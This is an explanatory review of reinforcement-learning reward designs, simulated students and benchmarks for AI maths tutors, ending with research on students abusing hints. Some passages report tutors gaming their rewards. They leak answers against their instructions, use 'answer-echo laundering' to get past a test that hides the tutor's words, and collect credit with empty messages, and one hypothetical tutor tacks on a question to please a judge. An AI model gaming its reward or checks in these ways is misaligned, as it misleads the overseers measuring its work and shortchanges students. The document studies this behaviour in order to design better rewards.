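The TutorRL tutor is a small open model with 7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model plays the student. They practise on maths problems that the student can solve alone between 1% and 60% of the time. After each conversation, the student attempts the same problem eight times with the full dialogue in view. A judge model also checks whether the tutor leaked the answer and whether its style was suitable, for example whether it talked too much. The main part of the reward is:

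> reward = share of attempts solved − λ × (1 if the judge objects, otherwise 0)

The developers choose λ, the weight of the penalty for giving away the answer. Suppose one tutor solves the problem outright, and the student then gets it right in 7 of 8 attempts, for a reward of 0.875 before any penalty. Another tutor only asks questions, and the student gets it right in 4 of 8, for a reward of 0.5. With no penalty, the first tutor gets the higher reward. With λ at 0.5, its reward drops to 0.375, so the second tutor's is higher. The two rewards are equal when λ is 0.375.

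The table shows results for the tutors that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained with different weights. The rise is the student's solve rate after tutoring minus the rate before, in percentage points.

| Penalty weight (λ) | Rise in solve rate | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
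| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The tutor with no penalty leaked almost every solution, although its system instruction was never to reveal the answer. Training can evidently override an instruction it conflicts with. Some leaks were less obvious than a full solution, such as asking the student to work out "2+3=?" as the last step.

The table's apparent trade-off between learning and restraint may not be real, because the student could read the tutor's solution during the test. Much of the 36-point rise may be copying, and the smaller rises further down needn't mean that the student understood less. The tutor trained with a weight of 1.0 also leaked more often than the one trained with 0.75, probably because of random variation between training runs. Developers using this method would have to find a good weight by trial and error, at roughly $400 a run.

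With the solve rate removed from the reward and only the judge's verdict left, the tutor leaked in 3.4% of conversations but raised the solve rate by only 7.6 points.

A tutor can also pass a leakage check while being wrong. The paper's example of good tutoring uses a problem about someone who gets 9 after pressing a calculator's square-root key instead of its squaring key. They had entered 81, so the right key would have given 81², or 6,561. The tutor works out for the student that the original number is 9², guides the student to 81, and then says 81 is the correct answer. The judge's instructions covered leakage and style, but not whether the maths was right. The test score should discourage such mistakes, but only indirectly.

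Macina and colleagues later retested a TutorRL tutor with a different judge and found that the tutor gave away the solution in 83% of conversations, compared with 93% for the model it was trained from. By that measure, the training made little difference.

### PEARL: a judge for the teaching

PEARL, which Chang and colleagues published in May 2026, rewards the tutor for how it teaches and does not test the student. Its simulated student is also more elaborate. The software breaks each problem into pieces of knowledge, such as the rule for expanding brackets, and tracks which ones the student has mastered. A separate profile sets how active, persistent, attentive and articulate the student is, and how quickly they understand. For each reply, the software first decides what the student will do, such as attempt a step or ask for help, and then writes the message. Developers can therefore create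 a weak student who keeps trying, or an able one who drifts off topic.

A judge model reads the whole conversation and scores the tutor on eight criteria: accuracy, avoiding leakage, completeness, managing cognitive load, Socratic guidance, metacognition, adapting to the student and emotional support. If the tutoring is incomplete, every score becomes zero. Without this rule, a tutor could score well by asking kind, well-phrased questions that never get the student to the end of the problem.

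The software rounds each score to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, so that tiny differences in the judge's marks don't affect training. It then takes a little off longer conversations:

> adjusted score = bottom of the score's band + (score − bottom of the band) × 0.98^(extra turns)

A score of 0.7 stands for the band from 0.6 to 0.8. If a conversation with that score takes ten turns more than the shortest complete one in its group, its score drops to 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.68. The score can't fall below 0.6, however long the conversation runs. Length therefore affects the ranking only between conversations that the judge puts in the same band.

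Finally, the software calculates a separate advantage for each of the eight scores, which puts them on the same scale, and then averages the advantages. If it averaged the raw scores instead, the score that varied most between conversations would have the most influence on training. For example, if accuracy ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 across a group and metacognition only from 0.3 to 0.5, training would mostly improve accuracy.

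The length penalty was needed to keep conversations short. When Chang and colleagues added the parts of their design one at a time, reinforcement learning without the penalty lengthened conversations from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. Adding the penalty brought them back to 6.9, although the scores for guidance and adaptivity fell slightly.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, used as an outside evaluator, gave the finished tutor an average of 84.2 out of 100, up from 69.1 before training. Its score for avoiding leakage rose from 41.1 to 76.5. This evaluator isn't fully independent, because PEARL's judge was trained on scores from the closely related Gemini 3 Pro. Better evidence comes from experienced teachers who compared conversations without knowing which model was which. They preferred PEARL to its starting model in 64% of comparisons and the starting model in 31%. But when they compared PEARL with GPT-5.1, which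 had only a Socratic prompt, they preferred GPT-5.1 in 52% of comparisons and PEARL in 38%.

PEARL's judge agreed with teachers on 82% of 300 pairs of conversations, but on only 69% of the pairs that were closest in quality.

### EDUARDO: a new problem without the tutor's words

Macina and colleagues went back to testing the student, but made copying harder. Their October 2026 design, EDUARDO, tests the student on a new problem that needs the same method. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the new problems by changing the numbers or the story. In one pair, the tutor helps the student add up the prime factors of 85,085, and the student must then do the same for 34,034 in the test. A student who remembers only the first answer, 53, will get the second problem wrong, because the correct answer is 50.

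During the test, the student can read its own earlier messages, but the software replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)". If the algebra student wrote "the 4 multiplies the 3 as well, so it's 4x − 12", that line stays visible and could help it solve 5(x − 2) = 35. If the student only wrote "ok" while the tutor explained, it has nothing useful to read.

The student is the same small Llama model that TutorRL used. It attempts the new problem 16 times before tutoring and 16 times afterwards. If it improves, the learning gain is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

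> gain = (solve rate after − solve rate before) ÷ (1 − solve rate before)

For example, a rise from 0.40 to 0.70 gives 0.30 ÷ 0.60, or 0.50. A rise from 0.80 to 0.90 also gives 0.50, so the tutor can score as high with a stronger student as with a weaker one. If the solve rate falls, the gain is the raw change, which is negative.

The software then multiplies a positive gain by an efficiency factor, which is 1 unless the tutor's messages or hidden reasoning are too long. Each message has a budget of 150 tokens (words or parts of words), and hidden reasoning has a separate budget of 512. If every message runs to 200 tokens and the reasoning stays within budget, the factor is 0.9. The reward for the student who went from 0.40 to 0.70 is then 0.50 × 0.9, or 0.45.

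The tutor gets that reward only if a judge model finds that the conversation passes two gates. The tutor must be factually correct, which includes not leaving a student's mistake uncorrected at the end, and it must not give away the solution. A conversation that fails either gate earns −0.2, however much the student improved. If the tutor gives away the solution, for example, the same rise from 0.40 to 0.70 earns −0.2 instead of 0.45.

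The judge fails a tutor that names the key method before the student has tried anything, even as a question. The tutor may name the method after an attempt, and it may demonstrate the method on a different example. It could therefore show the algebra student the full solution to 3(x − 5) = 12.

In TutorRL, the penalty for giving away the solution has to outweigh what the tutor gains by doing so. Macina and colleagues argue that a tutor gains nothing by giving it away under their test, so the gates don't need rebalancing for each model. They used the same settings to train models with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters. The three smaller tutors still gave away the solution in 25% to 32% of test conversations. The largest did so in 9%, the same as before training, so training mostly changed other aspects of its tutoring.

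### Why hiding the tutor's words wasn't enough

Macina and colleagues trained more versions of the smallest tutor, each without one part of the design. They gave every version the same test, on new problems with the tutor's words hidden.

| Version | Learning gain | Conversations with the solution handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the two gates | 0.23 | 61% |
| Trained with a test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% |
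| Trained with the tutor's words visible | 0.24 | 13% |

Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution far more often, yet the measured gain was almost the same. This is surprising because giving away the solution should not help on a test that hides the tutor's words.

One reason is that the student can copy a solution into its own messages. The software hides the tutor's "4x − 12 = 20", but if the student repeats the line, the copy stays visible. During development, the researchers saw tutors give the answer and ask the student to say it back. They called this "answer-echo laundering" and made it a reason to fail the correctness gate. The student's gain levelled off at about 0.24 whether it had worked out the solution or copied it.

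The student also seems to improve partly through its own work. Other tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, probably in part because the student had written out attempts at a similar problem. Some tutors even sent empty remarks and received credit for improvement that the student would have made anyway.

Telling therefore cost the tutor nothing unless the gates penalised it. As the paper puts it, "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned."

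The 13% in the last row is misleading. That version often used up its limit on hidden reasoning, so 27% of its messages reached the student empty, and an empty message can't leak anything.

The new test problem and the hidden words seemed to affect how the tutor taught. An automated scorer compared the tutors' replies with those of human teachers at the same point in a conversation. It rated the full design's reply above the teacher's 78% of the time, compared with 65% for the version without the gates, 65% for the version trained with the tutor's words visible, and 56% for the version trained without a new test problem. Each version comes from a single training run of the same small model, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

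The ablation also shows that simulated learning gain is a poor way to rank tutors. Every competent tutor in the paper scored between 0.19 and 0.29, although some gave away nearly every solution and others almost none.

### What the reward didn't ask for

EDUARDO doesn't directly reward any teaching technique, so changes in the tutor's technique give some idea of what worked on the simulated student used in training. Macina and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to categorize the largest tutor's moves before and after training, in conversations from a separate test with a different simulated student.

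| Move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a guiding question | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify something | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying an answer | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirming the student | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The tutor explained less and supplied fewer answers because the gates penalise handing over the solution. It asked more questions partly because it had to do something else instead. But it could have given more hints or analogies, and it asked for reasons instead. This fits the test, because a student that justifies a step has written down a reason it can use on the next problem.

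The tutor may not have discovered this entirely by itself. No prompt or reward named the move, but the tutor's training instructions came close to suggesting it by saying that students remember best what they choose, work out and "put into their own words". The tutor kept the habit in conversations without those instructions, so it had at least learned the move during training.

The tutor stopped setting the student independent work, because training on one problem at a time does not reward a tutor for gradually reducing its help.

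The tutor still rarely affirmed the student. The simulated student was a frozen model that couldn't get discouraged and quit, so training gave the tutor no signal that a student might need encouragement.

### How realistic the students are

The papers on TutorRL, PEARL and EDUARDO report no tests with real learners. This is common among the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues examined, of which 15 trained a tutor towards a teaching goal and only 10 measured what people learned. The value of the training therefore depends heavily on how closely the simulated students resemble real ones.

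Many simulated students are capable models told to act like learners. A model that knows how to expand brackets can't forget it on request, a problem that *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls the "competence paradox". The model may write 4x − 3 = 20 as instructed, then correct itself after a faint hint. A tutor that practises on such a student could learn that faint hints are enough to correct mistakes.

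Older simulated students ran on hand-written rules, so a student with a faulty rule for brackets would apply it every time. Those programs took a lot of work to build and couldn't hold an open conversation. Yuan and colleagues want developers to specify what a language-model student knows, where its mistakes come from and how it changes with teaching. TutorRL's student prompt falls well short of this, since the only information it gives the model about its knowledge is that it "may or may not know how to solve" the problem.

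A prompt adapted from TutorRL's predicts real pupils poorly. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had models predict each pupil's next message in online maths chats from Eedi between human tutors and middle-school pupils. With the adapted prompt, GPT-4.1 did the same kind of thing as the pupil, such as answering or asking for information, about half the time. When the pupil made a mistake, the model made the same one only 2.2% of the time. Even when given a summary of how the pupil behaved in that conversation, it matched only 19% of mistakes.

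Nobody could predict a pupil's every message, so a perfect score isn't a fair standard. But the errors were also systematic, with prompted models giving too many correct answers and writing too much. When a tutor asked whether one pupil was happy to enter an answer, the pupil wrote "yes", while a prompted model wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." Small models fine-tuned on real chats sounded more like pupils and matched the kind of message the pupil sent about two-thirds of the time, but they reproduced fewer than one in ten mistakes.

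PEARL's student is more convincing in some ways. Experts who saw one of its replies beside a real pupil's identified the real one 61.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The tutor's improvement from training also held when Chang and colleagues tested it with two other simulated students, so it had not just learned the quirks of one. But only 4.5% of messages from PEARL's student were plainly wrong attempts, and only 1.7% showed a misconception, so the tutor had little practice with a student who is confidently mistaken.

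Macina and colleagues used a weak model as the student and let it make its own mistakes instead of acting them out. The mistakes are real, but they are a language model's and not a child's. The training problems have to be hard enough for the Llama model to fail, which probably rules out anything as simple as 4(x − 3) = 20. A tutor can therefore become good at correcting Llama on hard problems without any practice in helping a 12-year-old who struggles with brackets. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated student lacks a child's feelings, working memory and misconceptions, and suggest training against a variety of students. All three designs cover only mathematics, where software can easily check an answer.

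### Students built from real records

Developers could instead build the simulated student from records of real ones. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on the records of chess players, English learners and maths students. It first trained one model for each subject on many people's records, then adapted it to individuals. For 30 chess players, the adapted models predicted the person's actual move 51.5% of the time, compared with 23.2% for GPT-5.4 when it was given a description of the player and their recent games.

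The researchers also measured how well the simulated students responded to guidance. After reading a tutor's explanation of a mistake, the chess models switched to the recommended move 91% of the time. The researchers didn't check whether the real player would have done the same. They treat a higher figure as better, but that is true only up to a point, because a student who always understood the tutor would get a perfect score and be a poor model of a person. In the chemistry course described earlier, students who got stuck gave a fully correct reply in their next message only about 40% of the time. The tasks are very different, but 91% still seems optimistic.

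Yang and colleagues then trained a tutor with a simulated chess student, and had eight competitive players rate its advice without knowing which tutor had written it. The table compares this tutor with one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student, and with the same tutor before reinforcement learning.

| Training | Advice without a misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 |
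| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 |
| Student built from real records | 90.5% | 3.31 |

Practising with GPT-5.4 as the student seems to have made the tutor slightly less accurate, so an unsuitable simulated student may be worse than none. The improvement in the last row may not be due to the realistic student, because that tutor's reward also included a penalty for misdescribing the board and a score for teaching style, and the GPT-5.4 version had neither. The penalty alone could explain much of the gain in accuracy.

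## Rubrics and benchmarks: what they measure

A developer who changes a tutor's prompt or training needs to know whether the tutor has improved. A trial with students takes months, so developers mostly score what the tutor writes. They often use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed way of scoring them.

Early researchers borrowed general-purpose metrics that compare a reply's wording with a model answer. Jurenka and colleagues point out that a system that always replies "Hello" can score well on some of these metrics, and that adding "teacher:" to the start of a reply can raise its score. There are also many good ways to respond to a student's mistake, so no single model answer can serve as the standard.

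### Choices in scoring a tutor

Scoring single replies takes little time, and raters find it less tiring than reading whole conversations. But raters need the whole conversation to judge whether a reply suits the point at which it was given. "What does the 4 multiply?" may be an excellent first reply to the student who wrote 4x − 3 = 20 but a poor fourth one.

Teaching experts give the most valid judgements, but they are slow, expensive and hard to recruit. Learners are easier to find, though they can't always tell whether a tutor is accurate or teaching well. An LLM judge is fast and cheap, and the developer can give it the correct solution, but it also makes mistakes.

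A developer can also choose between absolute ratings and comparisons. One rater's 5 out of 7 may be another's 3, and asking both raters which of two tutors was better removes much of that difference. However, comparisons take longer and can't show whether either tutor is good, and the order in which raters read the conversations can affect their choice.

### LearnLM's seven benchmarks

Jurenka and colleagues used seven benchmarks with different combinations of these choices and hoped they would be a first step towards evaluating AI tutors comprehensively. The table shows how LearnLM-Tutor compared with Gemini 1.0 with a tutoring prompt.

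| Benchmark | Source of the conversations | Scoring | Result for LearnLM-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner ratings | Paid learners chatting for 45 minutes about a video | Learners answer seven questions | Clearly better on one, confidence in using what they had learned |
| Message ratings | The same chats | Experts decide which of nine teaching moves each message called for, and whether the tutor made them | Clearly better at promoting engagement |
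| Conversation ratings | Subject experts playing students | Experts rate statements about the whole conversation | Clearly better on two statements |
| Paired comparisons | The same role-plays | Experts rank two conversations on five questions | Preferred on four |
| LLM critics | Prepared student messages | A separate judge prompt for each skill | Higher on several skills, including pointing out misconceptions |
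| Likelihood of human tutoring | Transcripts of human tutors | How probable the model finds the tutor's next message | Higher |
| Course interviews | Students on an online programming course | Interviews with ten users | No comparison with Gemini |

The LLM critics were the quickest to run, so the team used them to guide development and checked the results with human raters after each round of training. Average critic scores tracked average human ratings well across versions of the tutor, so the critics are useful for choosing between versions. They can still misjudge many individual replies, even when their averages are about right.

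The likelihood benchmark is based on the idea that a model that understands teaching should assign high probability to what good teachers say. The team corrected for general fluency by comparing the result with ordinary conversations. In one transcript, a human tutor praises a student's "amazing streak" and then asks for −4 to the power of 5. LearnLM-Tutor gave that message a score of 3.41, compared with 1.55 for Gemini. A high score means that the message was typical of tutoring, not necessarily that it was good tutoring.

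Only the interviews involved people taking a real course. Of the 113 students who signed up for the tutor, 74 used it. Nine of the ten interviewed preferred it to other course support, but three weren't confident they could keep learning to code without it. Experts reading single transcripts would probably have missed that dependence. None of the seven benchmarks tested what students had learned.

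### MathTutorBench: scoring one reply

*MathTutorBench* (2025), from a team led by Jakub Macina, tests whether a model can solve maths problems, understand a student's mistakes and write a good next message. It scores the message with a reward model trained to prefer replies that scaffold over replies that give the answer away. Questions that prompt students to find their own mistakes score highest. Replies that supply only the next step score lower, and replies that confirm a wrong answer or state something false score lower still. Running the whole benchmark on GPT-4o-mini costs less than $3.

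Macina and colleagues later used this reward model to test EDUARDO, their tutor trained with a simulated student. They cut off 500 human tutoring dialogues halfway through, had each model write the next message, and counted how often the reward model scored it higher than the human teacher's. The table shows these results alongside Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores for whole dialogues with a simulated student.

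| Tutor | Single reply preferred to the teacher's | Whole dialogues with the solution given away | Teaching in whole dialogues (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70% | 98% | 1.24 |
| TutorRL-7B | 67% | 83% | 2.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 5% | 4.75 |
| EDUARDO-27B | 89% | 9% | 4.50 |

Qwen3-14B almost matches Gemini on single replies but gave away nearly every solution when it ran the whole conversation. Some of the contrast in the last column is unreliable because Gemini judged itself and about a quarter of Qwen's dialogues ran out of space before they ended. Even so, a good reply partway through someone else's dialogue is poor evidence that a model can tutor.

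### TutorMoments: help at the right time

A benchmark that always rewards scaffolding will reward it even when the student is ready to work alone. TutorMoments, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in August 2026, tests whether a tutor gives the kind of help the student needs at that moment. *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, describes how the test works.

The test draws on transcripts of American children in grades 2 to 7 getting one-to-one maths tutoring online from volunteers and college students. Twenty-seven experienced teachers marked moments when the tutor should have made the problem more accessible or pushed for "rigour", for example by asking the student to justify an answer or try a harder problem. The test uses 260 moments of each kind.

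For each one, the software cuts the transcript just before the tutor's decision and lets a model take over for three messages, with Claude Opus 4.6 playing the student. An LLM judge then describes what the tutor did and sorts the description into categories. The score for rigour is:

> rigour = moments where the tutor pushed and did not over-help ÷ moments that called for a push

The scaffolding score works the same way for the other moments, and a third score is the share of all moments in which the tutor avoided over-helping.

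Teachers often disagreed about what a moment called for. When several gave an opinion, they were unanimous on scaffolding 68% of the time and on rigour 63% of the time, so the benchmark uses the majority view. The judge's reliability also varied. Zhang and colleagues compared its labels for human tutors' moves with labels based on the teachers' descriptions:

| What the judge looked for | Share of its detections that matched the teachers | Share of the teachers' cases it found |
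|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | 96% | 90% |
| A push for rigour | 76% | 55% |
| Over-helping | 72% | 68% |

The judge missed almost half of the pushes for rigour, so the rigour scores are the least trustworthy and may be too low. Other judges were worse at detecting some behaviours. GPT-5.5, for example, found only 46% of the over-helping.

### From 0.48 to 0.92

Zhang and colleagues tested each model with two prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model to use everything it knew about great tutoring. In the "evaluation-aware" prompt, they explained the trade-off between scaffolding, over-helping and rigour, and told the model to push when the student had mastered the basics. That prompt didn't reveal which kind of moment the model was facing.

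Macina and colleagues repeated the test on 100 moments, with Gemini models as the student and the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48 for rigour with the plain prompt and 0.92 with the evaluation-aware one, compared with 0.21 and 0.83 in the original test. The rise between prompts was large both times. However, the plain-prompt score more than doubled when the sample, student and judge changed, so neither plain-prompt score is a fixed property of the model.

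The high score shows that Claude can push for rigour well enough to satisfy a judge, so the low score isn't due to a lack of ability. The plain score is a better guide to what students get by default, and even that may be too high. Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary users often write much simpler prompts, such as "Act like a tutor".

However, part of the rise may come from how the benchmark scores replies. A tutor doesn't lose marks for scaffolding when rigour is called for, or for also pushing the student while it scaffolds. A tutor that always asks a guiding question and then "How do you know?" could therefore score well without making any judgement about the student.

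Zhang and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much each tutor's mix of moves differed between the two kinds of moment. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes are identical:

> divergence = sum over all moves of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is a move's share of the tutor's actions in one kind of moment, and q is its share in the other. For example, if a tutor with only two moves asks for reasons 70% of the time in one kind of moment and 40% in the other, the divergence is about 0.18.

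Claude Opus 4.8's divergence was about 0.18 with either prompt. Its rigour score quadrupled in that test, but it didn't distinguish between the two kinds of moment any more than before. The prompt seems to have changed how it tutored in general more than when it pushed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adapted more, with its divergence rising from about 0.14 to above 0.30. Most models given the longer prompt also relied heavily on one kind of push, asking for justification 2.8 to 5.1 times as often as the human tutors did.

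The rerun is also too small to rank close competitors. Its published rigour scores are all consistent with a total of 48 moments. If that is the total, Claude's plain score is 23 out of 48 and EDUARDO-27B's 0.44 is 21 out of 48, so they are only two moments apart.

### Why human tutors aren't the standard

The human tutors in Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026) scored 0.46 for scaffolding, 0.18 for rigour and 0.50 for avoiding over-help, well below most models with the longer prompt. *TutorMoments* explains that the teachers were looking for moments where the tutoring could have gone better, so the test contains an unusual number of human mistakes. The gap therefore doesn't mean that the models teach better than people.

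The human tutors still aren't a good model to copy. Macina and colleagues report that roughly 29% of the tutors' moves were telling the student something or solving the problem together. Some of that was probably justified, since the category includes explanations and worked examples, which beginners often need. But an AI tutor trained to use the same mix of moves would also reproduce the over-helping that the teachers criticised.

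Perczel and colleagues used human tutors as the reference for their model, TeachLM. In their data, students did close to 30% of the talking, tutors averaged 72 words per turn, and an hour's session had about 150 to 160 turns. The TutorMoments sessions were about as long but averaged 384 turns. Developers who want an AI tutor to behave like a human therefore have to choose which human tutors it should imitate. Some human habits are worth copying whichever tutors they choose, such as checking whether students can code before helping them with a project that requires it.

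### Harm to learning as a safety failure

Safety tests for chatbots usually check for toxic or dangerous content. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main danger from a tutor is that students gradually stop learning. In one of its examples, a student working on 3x + 5 = 20 asks, "Is x = 2?" A safe tutor has the student substitute 2 and check, while an unsafe one says that x is 5 and writes out the solution.

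The benchmark covers maths, physics and chemistry, and sorts harm into 11 categories, such as doing the student's thinking or discouraging them from checking their own work. It has 3,135 single questions and 2,820 longer conversations. A language model took ordinary problems and added requests that invite bad teaching, such as a demand for a shortcut. In the longer conversations, the student starts with a legitimate question and gradually pushes the tutor towards a particular failure.

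All 11 models tested gave harmful replies more than 60% of the time in at least five categories, even on single questions. In the longer conversations, average harm rose by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject. "Pedagogical" harm rose from 17.7% to 77.8%. This label seems to refer to the category about the student's relationship with the tutor (too much trust, dependence and emotional attachment), not bad teaching in general.

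The student also pushes harder in the longer conversations, so the rise can't be attributed to length alone. These are also stress tests, and ten of the models were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use of the strongest current tutors. "Harm" here means that a reply breaks a teaching principle. Nobody observed a student learning less from such a reply, and a student who had never solved such an equation might benefit from seeing the full solution.

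### Criteria from individual students

Most rubrics apply the same criteria to every student. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) takes its criteria from 300 published papers about how students with learning or behavioural difficulties acted and which responses helped. Language models turned the papers into 923 short dialogues, each ending with the student refusing to work, becoming distressed or causing some other difficulty. The tutor must either say what it would do next or plan several weeks of support. It passes if an LLM judge finds that it used at least one approach that had helped that kind of student.

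Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 67.0% of the immediate tasks and 43.3% of the long-term ones, or 55.8% overall. In one case that every model failed, a student refuses to present her work because she thinks it is wrong, and calls herself stupid. The documented response was to check with her that the work was accurate. The models told her that mistakes are fine, which leaves her believing she made one.

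*TutorCaseBench* also has a multiple-choice version, and concludes that models are better at choosing a suitable strategy than at producing one. This is true of the long-term tasks, but on the immediate tasks the three strongest models did slightly better when they wrote their own reply (67% to 68%) than when they picked from four options (62% to 63%).

Twelve university students compared a sample of the material with the original papers and rated how well the papers supported the rubrics, giving an average of 2.69 out of 3. This checks the source of the criteria, but not whether the judge applied them correctly. A tutor can also fail a rubric by giving a sensible response that the original researchers never tried.

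### Training and testing with the same rubric

Suppose an LLM judge counts any question as guidance. A tutor trained on its scores might solve the whole equation and add "Does that make sense?" If the developer then tests the tutor with the same judge, the tutor's score will go up even though its teaching has got worse. For example, TutorRL's own judge found far fewer leaked solutions after training, but a different judge later found only a small improvement.

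A judge can also be too closely fitted to the examples its developers used to write its prompt. Jurenka and colleagues warn that such a judge may miss subtler faults in new replies. This is one reason to keep human raters for the final check.

For EDUARDO, Macina and colleagues used different judges and simulated students in training and testing. A Qwen model judged the tutor during training, while Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the tests. A Llama model simulated the student in training, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in TutorMoments. The training reward also didn't include TutorMoments' scores for scaffolding and rigour. With the plain prompt, the 27-billion-parameter tutor's rigour score still rose from 0.31 before training to 0.44 after it, so the tutor had learned more than how to score well with one judge.

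Separate tests can also show where training didn't help. On dialogues from Eedi, the MathTutorBench reward model scored the trained tutor's replies higher than the human tutor's 82.3% of the time, slightly less often than before training (84.3%).

Changing the judge doesn't remove assumptions that all the judges share. EDUARDO's training penalised giving away solutions, and the MathTutorBench reward model, built by some of the same researchers, gives higher scores to replies that withhold them. If a beginner needed a full explanation, both could be wrong in the same way. TutorMoments protects better against this shared error because teachers decided what each moment called for.

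### Do rubric scores predict learning?

There is almost no direct evidence that tutors who score well on benchmarks help students learn more. Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet examined whether this is true of TutorMoments with real students. Ai2 also says that the scores measure only the tutor's behaviour.

In the closest direct test, Lee and colleagues found that ratings of how much help each reply gave barely improved predictions of exam results, but nearly all those replies were very direct. Khan Academy had a similar experience when Khanmigo moved to a newer model. It gave away far fewer answers but did not clearly help students more.

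Simulated students' learning gains barely separate good tutors from bad ones, so they don't supply the missing evidence. In Macina and colleagues' tests, the gain was 0.19 with Qwen3-14B and 0.21 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the two models' teaching scores were far apart.

Asking learners which tutor they prefer is no substitute for measuring how they perform. Stanford AI Lab describes an experiment in which people performed better after personalised AI training than after the standard training, even though they found the personalised training less helpful.

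Rubrics also leave out what the student does. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* argues that rubrics assume both the tutor and the student want to work through the difficulty.

To test a rubric properly, researchers would need to score several tutors with it, assign students to those tutors at random, and give everyone an unassisted test some weeks later. If the rubric works, students of the higher-scoring tutors should do better on the test. Comparing high- and low-scoring conversations with a single tutor would be easier, but able students probably draw better tutoring out of a model and would do better on the test anyway.

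## Hint abuse and getting around an answer-withholding tutor

A tutor that withholds answers depends on the student's cooperation. Some students click through its hints without reading them, keep asking until it gives the answer, or open another chatbot. Researchers saw similar behaviour long before language models, in tutoring programs that gave a fixed sequence of hints ending with the answer.

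### Gaming the system

Gaming the system means trying to succeed at a learning task by exploiting how the software works instead of thinking about the material. Baker's *Gaming the System* traces the first report of it to 1973, when students took computer lessons by teletype. One common form is hint abuse, asking for hints to get the answer rather than to understand the step. The algebra student could click through four hints in a few seconds and copy the fifth, "Write 4x − 12 = 20." Another is rapid guessing, such as entering 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn until the program accepts one.

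Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger described hint abuse in 2000 and linked it to poorer learning. Roll, Aleven and McLaren's *The Help Tutor* cites a later analysis in which 30% of students' actions were consecutive hint requests made too quickly for the students to have read the hints.

Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, compared gaming with other ways of not working. They watched 70 American students aged about 12 to 14 use a tutoring program for two lessons on scatterplots. An observer watched each student in a fixed order for 20 seconds at a time, using peripheral vision, and recorded the first behaviour they saw. The observer counted it as gaming if the student made several rapid, systematic wrong answers or help requests in that time.

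Gaming took up only 3% of the time, but the observers saw 24% of the students do it at least once. Students who gamed more scored lower on the final test, with a correlation of −0.38. What students knew beforehand correlated with their final scores about as strongly (0.32). Chatting about other things took up 11% of the time, but its correlation with test scores was only −0.19, which could be due to chance.

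Weaker students gamed more, so the researchers also compared students who had started at the same level. The eight who gamed most averaged 44% on the final test, while 24 equally weak students whom nobody saw gaming averaged 68%. With so few students, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10), and the study can't show that gaming caused it. The observers saw each student only about eight times, so they probably missed some gaming. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*, a later paper, reports that 10% to 40% of students game at least sometimes across the systems studied.

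### When the last hint is a worked example

A student who clicks straight to the last hint may want an example to study. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, looked for these students in the logs of a geometry tutor. They estimated how long each student thought about a final hint:

> thinking time = (time to enter the answer − typing time) + (time on the next step − usual time on such a step)

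The second bracket accounts for students who type the answer first and think about it afterwards. Suppose the algebra student takes 8 seconds to enter the line from the last hint, including 1 second of typing, and then spends 12 seconds on a step that usually takes 9. The estimated thinking time is (8 − 1) + (12 − 9) = 10 seconds. The researchers used each student's median times so a long interruption would not distort the result.

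Students who thought longer about final hints improved more, with a correlation of 0.48. Total time on the tutor was a much weaker predictor, at 0.23. In a second group, which had to name the theorem behind each answer, the correlation with thinking time was 0.41. These groups had only 18 and 19 students, and careful students might have learned more anyway. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat every quick request for the last hint as abuse. What the student does after reading the hint is more informative, but this method only measures a student's overall habits, so a tutor can't use it to decide when to step in.

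### What students do with chatbots

In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) analysed 500 logged conversations between university students and chatbots. In 400 of them, the chatbot was an optional tool that guided students with questions, hints or practice. The other 100 came from a computer science course that encouraged students to use an unrestricted chatbot for all their coursework. GPT-5 rated the students' messages, and its ratings of what students wanted agreed fairly well with human ratings.

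Students mainly wanted answers in 66.5% of the guided conversations and 92% of the unrestricted ones, and mainly explored ideas in 15.5% and 2%, respectively. The courses differed in subject and in how they used the chatbot, so the restrictions may not explain the whole gap. One of the guided tools also drilled students on past exam questions, and the researchers accept that its low score for exploration reflects that purpose.

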